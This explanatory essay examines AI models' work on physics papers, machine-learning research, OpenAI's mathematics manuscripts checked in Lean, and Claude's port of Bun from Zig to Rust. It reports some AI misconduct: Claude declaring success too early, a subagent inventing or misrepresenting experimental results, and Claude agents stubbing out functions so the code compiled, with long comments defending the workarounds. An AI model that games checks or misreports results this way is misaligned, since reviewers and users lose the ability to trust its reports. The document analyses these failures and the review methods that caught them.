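Credit is divided less exactly than responsibility. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Claude performed all the calculations, including the one for soft radiation. According to the essay, GPT solved that integral, which a reader of the paper alone would not know.

### Was the supervision the physics?

Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, pointed out that Schwartz was not exactly unbiased, since his essay appears on the website of Claude's maker and tells readers that a $20 subscription will change their lives. An anonymous commenter below the post objected that Schwartz had to correct Claude's nonsense constantly, and asked how many problems he had tried before finding one that worked. Schwartz says he chose this problem deliberately, and he criticises autonomous "AI scientist" projects for running hundreds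 of trials and calling the best one interesting. The constant corrections may have been the part of the work that required a physicist.

Much of his account supports it. The models all failed when given the brief alone. Claude could not find the fault in its central formula because it treated the formula as correct. Schwartz's rules kept his calculations out of the conversation, but he could still tell Claude what he knew. In a prompt that only someone trained in the field could have written, he told Claude that the formula it was using held only for three particles, and that it had to start from the general one and expand.

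Claude did, however, calculate a jet function that was new to the literature, which is much more work than telling someone to derive it. Professors routinely point out errors in students' reasoning, and nobody concludes that the students did no physics. Schwartz admits that the comparison is inexact, since no student would have given him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect.

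The objection refutes the idea that a model can produce such a paper by itself, which Schwartz also rejects, but it doesn't show that he did the calculation. It also limits who can expect a similar speed-up, because he saved months on work he already knew how to do. Natelson adds that the tools do best in well-explored areas, and that a colleague found them much less effective on higher-dimensional problems that few people have studied.

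Schwartz says that physicists are reading and using the paper and that a follow-up project will compare it with experimental data. Both are encouraging, but neither is an independent derivation, so confidence in the result still depends mainly on his checks. His essay is credible partly because so much of it is unfavorable to the product.

### An idea that passed peer review

A month earlier, the physicist Steve Hsu had gone further and taken the idea for a paper from a model. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu says he was testing GPT-5 on an article he had written in 2014 when it proposed a new line of research. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the law that governs how a system changes does not depend on the system's present state. Physicists have proposed "nonlinear" versions in which it does, but these tend to conflict with relativity. GPT-5 suggested slicing space-time into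 successive moments in different ways and requiring a theory to give the same result for every slicing. Hsu had one model generate each step and separate models check it, using GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max. *Physics Letters B* accepted the resulting paper after peer review.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, first called the paper unnecessary. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he wrote that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had answered its question 35 years earlier. On 7 December he updated the post with a more serious charge, that the test was wrong. In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, Oppenheim (2025) argues that the test detects whether a theory is local, meaning that the law at each point depends only on what is at that point. It rejects nonlocal theories even when they are linear, and it accepts the physicist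 Steven Weinberg's 1989 theory, which is local but nonlinear and conflicts with relativity.

Entanglement causes that conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of entangled particles, and the law governing Bob's particle depends on its average spin, which starts at zero. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, Bob's must point down. The average changes, so the law governing Bob's particle changes at once, however far away he is. Oppenheim argues that GPT-5's test can't detect this because the test doesn't involve entanglement.

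Hsu replied under the blog post. He asked whether Oppenheim agreed with David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran that their more recent nonlinear model escaped the old objections. That model fails the new test, so Hsu suggested that the test might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He also thought the question was worth revisiting through quantum field theory, because conclusive proofs of impossibility are notoriously hard to produce in physics. His reply answers the charge that the paper was unnecessary better than it answers the charge that the paper tested the wrong property.

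In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri found the idea neat and thought the test might still be useful for ruling out models like Kaplan and Rajendran's. He also pointed to a 1994 result by Torre and Varadarajan, which shows that the slicing method breaks down in more than two dimensions. GPT-5 had not connected this result with the problem. Hsu answered that the 1994 result concerns evolution between distant slices, whereas his conditions concern tiny changes to a slice. In February 2026 Diósi, in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, agreed with Oppenheim that the paper's central claim is incorrect but disagreed with him about the physics. Diósi argued that nonlinear theories of this kind give the same result for every slicing even though they allow signals faster than light.

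Oppenheim had also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the article. None of them found the flaw until he pointed it out, and GPT-5.1 then called his challenge "exactly the right one". Schwartz's three models missed a constant that an expert could spot. Hsu, the journal's reviewers and the models that checked the steps all accepted an argument whose equations looked sound but which, if Oppenheim is right, answered a different question. Schwartz could compare his results with known ones and with a simulation. Fewer such comparisons are available for a new idea, so the reader has to ask whether the test measures what it is supposed to.

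Hsu compared AI to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. Oppenheim praised Hsu's openness, though the journal article disclosed less than the essay. In the acknowledgements of *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) says that he used AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", that he checked everything, and that he takes full responsibility. A commenter under Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* was surprised that the article omitted GPT-5's role in the main idea. If a statement of responsibility leaves out what the model did, readers know who is accountable for errors but not where to look for them.

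### Physics with newer models

Schwartz's list of faults describes Opus 4.5, the model he used in December 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Later cases needed less steering. In early 2026 four physicists used GPT-5.2 Pro on a problem about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists, one of whom worked at OpenAI, then spent a week going through the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

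By July, Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Francesco Zamponi had published a proof about how tightly packed particles jam. Numerical work had long indicated that two quantities add up to exactly one, but nobody had proved it. Spider's Web's *Noblista użył Claude’a do fizyki. Tak powstał nowy dowód* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 derived most of the proof with minimal supervision. The two physicists found inaccuracies in an earlier version, and the model corrected them. The physicists also cut passages they found unclear before signing the paper.

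A September calculation came closest to the commission Schwartz had wanted. People at Anthropic described the problem to Claude in one sentence, asking for a particle-scattering quantity to an accuracy that specialists had considered out of reach, and then mostly told it to keep going. Woit (2026), in *Some HEP-TH News*, puts the cost at one to two thousand dollars. Claude apparently used known methods. The people prompting it could leave it alone because Lance Dixon, a physicist elsewhere, had independent techniques for testing such results, and he validated the answer.

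Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, chose a problem outside his usual field that autumn. He proposed a strategy for making part of the Standard Model, the basic theory of particle physics, more mathematically rigorous, and refined it with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts. Astra led the proof and ran tests that Craig and his colleagues proposed. Woit, in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, doubts Craig's choice of problem. He considers the 123-page result a modest advance on an approach that others had abandoned for good reason, though he had not followed the details.

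Schwartz has also changed his own method and now looks for "Claude-shaped" problems that suit the model's breadth and speed, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, a report on his second guest post for Anthropic in October 2026. He built BootLoops, an open-source toolkit for exact calculations, which computed 30 difficult integrals, 15 of them for the first time. NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* says that Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce results from one of his papers, for which the original code had taken him weeks.

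Because the same equations appear in many subjects, Schwartz applied the toolkit to forestry, genetics and linguistics, and reported 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. Claude still claimed success too early, and its results were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist warned Schwartz that one finding would probably be met with indifference, then helped him turn it into a better model. Schwartz told readers that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to simply agree with them in unfamiliar ones, which include most of the 18.

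## Scientists and mathematicians judge finished research by AI

Schwartz followed his model's work closely enough to correct it. Later in 2026, other experts received AI research only when it was finished. Agents wrote papers in six days on two machine-learning researchers' own unpublished questions, and the researchers graded both papers and rejected them. In October OpenAI gave mathematicians 722 manuscripts at once. A computer had checked every step of the proof for fewer than half of the main results.

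### Two papers written by agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

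The two questions came from submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The original authors wrote them without hinting at a promising approach. Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each question with its own computer, access to the open web, $3,000 for running the model and further credits for experiments. The team patched one software bug, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The agents did everything else, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed processors.

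One question was whether researchers could split a language model's "persona" into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A persona is the model's stable habits of behaviour, such as being cheerful or cautious. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, an author of the original study, gave the agent's paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject". The agent appeared to have picked its five traits by hand, and when it tried ten, the results no longer held. It had also trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words. A model trained to write "wonderful" would therefore score as cheerful for using the word, even if its behaviour had not otherwise changed. The agent conceded in the paper that its method worked no better than an existing one in a fair comparison, so Africa could not see what problem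 it solved.

The other question concerned models that make predictions from tables, such as clinical or financial records. Their accuracy can drop unnoticed when new records differ from the examples they work from. The agent had to design an alarm for such drops that used the model's inner workings and ignored harmless differences. It tried a handful of internal signals, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave this paper 1 out of 6. He agreed from experience that these signals didn't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had also proposed a simpler alarm. Nguyen recognised it as either a published method or a fraction of another, but couldn't tell which because two parts of the paper described it differently. The simpler alarm beat two competing methods on artificial data, but on real data its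 score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Both reviewers found the prose hard to read. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents gave those ideas up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and did not look for another. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

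### What two rejections can show

To see whether a different model would do better, Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software, with the same budgets. The model made more use of real data, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The team judged this run itself and reports no grade from Nguyen. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in AI research.

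Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents fail. Agents that succeeded at such questions half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. By the usual 5% standard, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%, and even that assumes the team chose the questions at random, which it did not. The reasons for the rejections are more informative than their number, because the same faults appeared in two pilot runs, both main runs and the rerun.

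The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Several leaders of the project are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this, and published both reviews in full so that other experts can disagree.

### Would another judge have noticed?

Most people who commission research haven't spent months answering the same question themselves, but many of Africa and Nguyen's objections didn't require that experience. The paper on personas had no charts of its results in the main text, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. Anyone trained in statistics can ask why five traits should represent all traits.

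Better evidence comes from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a review form. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it criticised the hand-picked traits, the word counts and the generalisation from a few signals to all signals. But it listed these faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The subagent may also have been a poor judge, since both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

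Other faults took specialist knowledge to spot. Only someone who knew the literature would have recognised the simpler alarm as other people's work. Africa added a criticism that an outsider could hardly have made, though he said he would leave it out of a real review. He said the agent had missed the point of his own paper, which was partly to give developers a space of traits to search when training future personas.

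No human expert reviewed the papers without knowing their origin, so it is unclear how an ordinary referee would have scored them. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

A reader of the PDF also has to trust that the experiments took place as described. The team found five cases in the logs where a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five. If it had missed one, Africa and Nguyen might well have seen no sign of it in the finished paper.

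### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A complete mathematical proof is easier to judge because the whole argument is on the page. A reader who can follow it doesn't need to know how anyone found it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, but thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line telling the model to solve a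 problem fully even if it was "open". OpenAI summarised the model's reasoning for only ten of the families.

One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which holds that a certain function has no zeros where a coordinate called the real part exceeds 1/2. The model's proof, if correct, rules out zeros above 7/8. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would immediately win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. He was reacting to the claimed result, so his praise doesn't establish that the proof is correct. This result was also one of the exceptions to OpenAI's standard procedure, and people had edited the text to make it easier to read.

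### What a formal proof establishes

Lean is a language in which people or models can write mathematics so exactly that a computer can check each step. Take the claim that two even numbers add up to an even number. Lean's standard library defines a number as even if it equals some whole number added to itself. So a = r + r and b = s + s, and therefore

a + b = (r + s) + (r + s)

which has the required form. The computer checks that each line follows from the definitions and the earlier lines by a permitted rule. If the author writes a + b = r + s by mistake, the computer rejects the proof.

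Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written. The twin prime conjecture says that pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 never run out. In formal terms, for every whole number N from zero upwards, there is a whole number p such that p is greater than N *and* both p and p + 2 are prime. Suppose somebody writes instead that there is a p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then both are prime. Then p = 0 always works, because zero is never greater than N and the statement requires nothing more. Lean would correctly accept this one-line proof, but it doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture.

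Such slips are common enough that Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the page for a public collection of problems written in Lean, includes a request for contributors to correct "misformalisations". Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, but not the proof.

A proof that a computer can check may save mathematicians a great deal of work. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, September 2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, with a smooth flow reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked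 proofs. Nobody could follow all of that work, but mathematicians can accept the theorem without doing so if the formal proof is sound.

Experts judging the proof need to know what the theorem states. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem and accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that OpenAI claims two of them, and that its proof includes a smooth external force acting on the fluid. The rules allow this force, but the proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can also break down without one. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the institute has called the problem "apparently" solved and wants mathematicians to examine the proof.

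Checking a proof in Lean also can't show who deserves credit for it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denies this.

### New, and worth having

A theorem can be correct but already known. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had instead found existing solutions the keeper of the list of Erdős problems had missed. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that some of the research in the 2026 manuscripts also duplicated earlier work.

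Mathematicians may value a result that programmers could reasonably ignore. One manuscript is about multiplying matrices, large grids of numbers, which takes up much of the world's computing. The work grows roughly as the width of the grid raised to some power, and the model's claimed result lowers the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. Doubling the width would then multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the advance to a record-shattering long jump. But the formula leaves out a constant factor that can be huge, and according to an assessment that thezvi quotes, nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

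### The results that people have to read

About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to OpenAI's repository, as cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 127 of the 372 problems, or 34%, and Tom's Hardware gives 300 results. OpenAI has promised to add more formal proofs, and one family can hold several results, so the counts may be from different dates or cover different things. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no formal proof by the repository's figure.

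Little of the number theory seems to have been formally verified. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

OpenAI describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors. On 7 October it withdrew three, all without Lean proofs, leaving 719. A sign error that Lean would have rejected had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's later account credits experts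 with finding the error.

No one seems to have independently confirmed any of the named results by the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In the days after the release, thezvi argued that the proofs must be fairly reliable, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they had found few. Many of the papers are more than 100 pages long and slow to read, which weakens that evidence.

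The writing makes the papers slower to judge. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Hector Pasten, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought better of the papers he looked at, at least of how they cited other people's work. The list of abstracts alone takes up about 40 pages.

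If an expert needs a month to check each of the 216 main results without a formal proof, checking them all would take 18 years of expert time. The model produced them in about 27 days of computing, at three hours each. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, which would have spared readers much of this work.

OpenAI had been more careful in August, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, all with Lean proofs, and the company accepted responsibility for their correctness. In October it promised to correct or withdraw faulty manuscripts, which helps only after someone has found the fault. Engadget wrote that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results, but the group said that its involvement was not validation.

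Sutherland also wants OpenAI to release the problems its model failed to solve. The 372 families amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but that isn't the model's success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. A reader deciding how far to trust a paper without a formal proof would want to know how often the model had produced convincing but wrong proofs.

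### What a machine check can replace

Mathematics and machine-learning research both include some work that a machine can check and some that needs judgement. A computer could have checked much of what the agents did for Kirgis and colleagues. It could count the pages, and a single script could reproduce all of a paper's results. But rerunning a calculation doesn't show that the agent chose the right traits or a sensible way to measure them. Nguyen mainly objected to the step from "these signals failed" to "all signals fail". Lean rejects such steps, but someone would first have to define "signal" precisely, and choosing that definition is a large part of the research.

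The mathematical results without Lean proofs also need expert readers, who at least have the whole argument in front of them. For results with Lean proofs, experts can skip the longest part of the job, which is following the argument to see whether it holds. Schwartz's checks of his physics paper could expose errors but could not rule them out, and the same is true of software tests. For the statement it proves, a Lean proof comes much closer to ruling out errors, even when people know little about how the model found it.

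Many mathematicians want a proof to do more than establish that a statement is true. In an open letter after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists warned that using open problems to test AI models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed the letter. Mathematicians can learn something new from a clear proof by a person or an AI, but they learn very little from an unreadable one, even if Lean verifies every line.

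## A million lines of code that no person read in full

Little software comes with a formal proof, but much of it comes with tests, and developers can also check a new program against the working one it replaces. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner relied on both when he had Claude translate Bun, a program he created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The change added just over a million lines in 11 days, and no person had read all of them when he merged it into Bun's main code.

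Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside a browser. It also installs the packages those programs depend on, bundles their files and runs their tests. Developers download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so the company that makes the model also owns the software and employs Sumner. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the fullest account of the port and discloses these ties at the top.

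### Why rewrite a program that works

Sumner wanted to get rid of memory bugs. A program has to release each block of memory it takes exactly once. If it never releases a block, it "leaks" memory, and its memory use keeps growing. If it uses a block after releasing it, or releases it twice, it can crash or corrupt data. JavaScript reclaims memory automatically, but Zig programmers have to manage it themselves, and Bun mixes the two. The last Zig version of Bun fixed a long list of such bugs, including one that leaked about 6.5 KB each time a program set up a certain kind of encrypted session.

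A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run. Rust's compiler rejects many memory mistakes at that stage, and Rust frees a block of memory automatically when its owner goes out of use. Sumner had considered stricter house rules for the Zig code, but somebody would have had to enforce them. He estimates that translating the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time for other fixes. He says he would never have done that, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time.

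He gave the experiment a week and did not expect it to work. On 5 May, after the unfinished code caused an online argument, he wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", according to heise's *AI Porting*. He merged the code nine days later.

### Preparing the job

Before Claude wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with it how the usual patterns in Bun's Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide of about 600 lines, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. One rule barred agents from using unchecked memory addresses just to silence the compiler.

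Agents then went through Bun's data structures and recorded in a table how long each piece of memory had to stay valid. Two reviewing agents challenged the entries. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026) reports, based on the port's public files, that the table had 2,253 rows and that the translating agents had to look up their file in it instead of deciding again how long memory had to stay valid. michaellady, a GitHub user, compiled this analysis with five research agents and has already retracted one claim in it, so its details deserve some caution.

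Sumner himself made two large decisions, to translate everything at once and to keep the Rust as close to the Zig as possible, leaving improvements for later. A literal translation makes for clumsy Rust, but anyone who knows the old code can compare the two versions side by side.

He first tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it, and another applied their corrections. He then extended this to the whole program, using about 50 workflows (scripts that hand tasks to agents in a loop). At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. They wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute. Danjou's *Bun shipped 1M lines in nine days* puts a good pace for reviewing unfamiliar code at 200 lines an hour, so a person would have needed six and a half hours to review one minute of that output.

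The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, not counting Sumner's own time. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic employees don't have to pay this amount.

### One author and two hostile reviewers

Sumner based his adversarial review on the observation that people who write code want it merged, which makes them poor judges of whether it is ready. He thinks Claude has the same bias, so he gave each reviewing agent a fresh context window, the text a model works from. Each reviewer received the changes but none of the author's reasoning, and its only job was to find faults. In the trial, the reviewers also checked that each new file behaved like the Zig original.

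One of the bugs they caught concerned pipes, the channels through which one program passes output to another. Bun leaves some of this work to libuv, a library written in the older language C. In Claude's first version, closing a pipe would have gone like this:

1. Bun holds a block of memory that describes the pipe, and asks libuv to close the pipe.
2. libuv keeps the block's address and finishes the job a moment later.
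3. Meanwhile the Rust code reaches the end of its section, and Rust automatically frees the block.
4. libuv uses the block, although that memory may now hold something else.
5. libuv calls a Bun function that frees the block a second time.

Rust's compiler reported no problem because it can't check what a C library will do later. The fault came from Rust's automatic cleanup, which was one of the main reasons for choosing the language. Zig would not have freed the block in step 3 without an explicit instruction. The correction stops Rust from freeing the block. The command is called "leak", but no memory leaks because the function in step 5 still frees the block, as AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) explains.

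Sumner presents this as one of many bugs the reviewers caught. His examples show that they could find subtle bugs, but not how often they did.

### Correcting the process instead of the code

When Claude had translated every file, nothing worked. Sumner had agents untangle circular dependencies between parts of the program, and the compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which he used as a work queue. A workflow sorted the errors by file and divided them among the 64 agents, and two reviewers again checked each batch of repairs. An advantage of such a queue is that the compiler, not a model, determines when an item is finished.

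Sumner had asked the agents to get the code to compile, and Claude soon began to "stub out" functions that didn't, replacing their contents with a placeholder. This shortcut worked because a function that is supposed to save a file will compile even if it does nothing. Claude also wrote suspiciously long comments to justify its workarounds.

Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. He says the problem disappeared within a few hours. The new rule applied to every file the agents had yet to change. If he had replaced the stubs by hand, he would have fixed one file while dozens of agents kept taking the same shortcut in others.

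He had done something similar two minutes into the full translation. Agents sharing one copy of the code were running commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so he had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid those commands, and later divided the agents among four copies. Written instructions weren't always enough. Some of Bun's tests deliberately use up a computer's resources, so he had the operating system limit the memory and processing power they could use, though the machine still crashed several times.

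Instructions also tend to go unfollowed if nothing enforces them. The porting guide required a status note at the end of every translated file, but michaellady found only one in the merged code. A later clean-up may have removed others. At least one placeholder also stayed in the code. Claude had put a small number in the part of Bun that stores file names, with a comment saying it was a stand-in until a later phase. The placeholder cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.

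### Old tests for new code

Sumner already had an acceptance test, which is used to decide whether a customer accepts a piece of work. Bun's own tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and test Bun from the outside, so they can run unchanged on the Zig or Rust version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks.

The first complete runs left 972 test files failing, and two days later 23 were still failing. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He checked that the tests had run, and tried a number of commands by hand. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

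Some tests did change. michaellady lists several adjustments from the last 48 hours before the merge and suspects that the team was fitting the tests to the new program. Sumner's post gives an innocent explanation for one kind of change. A test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun rejected it. The Rust version needed less memory for each level and could read the file, so the test failed because the program had improved. But nobody can tell an outdated test from an inconvenient one without looking at the change. When the code is too long to read in full, changes to the tests are a good use of limited reading time.

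### What Sumner read

Sumner read the porting guide and the memory table. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows and read their output for signs of trouble. He also checked whether the reviewers were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust. He read "a lot of the code" in both languages side by side, but does not say how much.

He can't have read all of it. Danjou calculates that one person reading 200 lines an hour would need 631 working days. Even skimming one line per second without sleeping would take 280 hours, which is longer than the whole port took.

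No one else formally approved the change either. According to michaellady, GitHub's data shows no approving review by a human. Danjou writes that reviewers "clicked approve" but cites no record of it, and the GitHub data is better evidence. michaellady thinks the lack of any human approval step is at odds with such a careful method. Sumner merged the change himself. He says he was confident enough to commit to the Rust version by merging it, but not yet to ship it as a finished release.

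The merge also made later checking harder because it recorded the port as a single change in Bun's main history. A developer who traces a new bug back may learn only that it arrived with the rewrite, and nobody can undo one faulty part without undoing the whole port. Danjou would have split the work into 52 smaller changes, one for each workflow file. He sells a tool for doing this, but other companies' tools would also have worked.

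Shortly before the merge, the team also deleted its internal audit notes. The notes listed 26 differences in behaviour between the two versions and 23 places where the compiler had produced wrong machine code. Rust's compiler assumes that while one part of a program is allowed to change some data, no other part will touch it. The translated code sometimes broke that rule, so the finished program could keep using an out-of-date value. Agents had started from 277 suspicious places and confirmed the 23 by examining the machine code, an unusually thorough check. michaellady recovered the notes, compared them with the merged code, and found that 22 of the 23 had fixes and one seemed to have been forgotten.

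### Were the tests good enough?

Sumner justified the merge by pointing to the tests, but those tests had let through all the bugs that made him want to leave Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley (2026), asks why the same tests should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed code. The question is fair even though Kelley isn't neutral. He had long disapproved of Bun's code, and its donations to his foundation stopped after the acquisition.

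In the port, the tests only checked that the Rust version behaved like the Zig version in the cases they covered. Sumner was counting on Rust's compiler and automatic cleanup to remove the old memory bugs. Kelley is still right about behaviour that no test covered, because the port could introduce new faults there without anyone noticing.

By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in Zig and broke in Rust, and he says the team has fixed them all. One made Bun crash on certain text files with an odd number of bytes. Another printed a stray letter after package names, so that "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr". The new version also fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release. In one demonstration, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory after bundling the same project 2,000 times, while the new one levelled off at 609 MB. Comparing the number of regressions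 with the number of fixes isn't fair, however, because the team had gone looking for old bugs to fix, while new ones are found only when someone runs into them.

michaellady suggests giving the old and new versions the same inputs, including random ones, and comparing what they do. This would have tested behaviour that Bun's developers never thought to write a test for. After the merge, the team did start feeding random input to every part of Bun that reads files or code. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people review. Testing of this kind is good at finding crashes, but it will usually miss a wrong answer unless there is something to compare the answer with.

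### When Claude reviews Claude

Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. An assertion, for example, checks that something the programmer expects is true. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the version that users receive, along with everything inside it. Claude translated Zig's assertions into `debug_assert!`. One assertion contained the instruction that added a file to a list Bun needs for updating a web page while its developer edits the code. The released version lacked that instruction, so these updates failed in some projects.

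The developers' own version kept the assertion and worked. Two reviewers also checked every line before the agents committed it, so at least two copies of Claude had let this translation through. Similarly, three different models all missed the same constant in Schwartz's physics paper. A reviewer with a fresh context window doesn't see the author's reasoning and may not share its bias, but it still has the same gaps in knowledge. Sumner doesn't report trying another company's model as a reviewer, so we can't tell how many of the 19 it would have caught.

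The port also needed the compiler and the tests because they didn't share Claude's blind spots. But Claude again did much of the checking after the merge. Sumner reports 11 rounds of security review by Claude Code Security, another Anthropic product. According to michaellady, a follow-up change within two days of the merge dealt with 36 security problems, some of which may have come over from the Zig code. According to the change's description, the team had also thrown out three automatically applied fixes. Two had created new memory faults, and the third had not closed the security hole it was meant to close.

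### The 13,000 uses of "unsafe"

Rust's compiler can't check everything, least of all what happens inside a C library, so programmers can mark passages of code "unsafe". This permits operations the compiler can't verify and makes the programmer responsible for them. In July Bun's Rust code contained about 13,000 of these markers, covering some 27,000 of its 780,000 lines. Critics could reasonably ask what Bun had gained from a safe language if its code bypassed the protection so often.

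Sumner answers that 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line, typically a call to a C library or an address that came from C++, and that Zig had no such marker. Reviewers can use the markers to decide where to start. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the 27,000 lines in about 17 working days, compared with 631 for the whole change. But the count understates the danger because, as AkitaOnRails points out, Rust also lets a programmer declare a call to a C library safe, and the compiler doesn't check that it is. AkitaOnRails openly favours the rewrite, and used Claude Fable 5 and an OpenAI model as technical judges.

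### From Claude Code to a stable release

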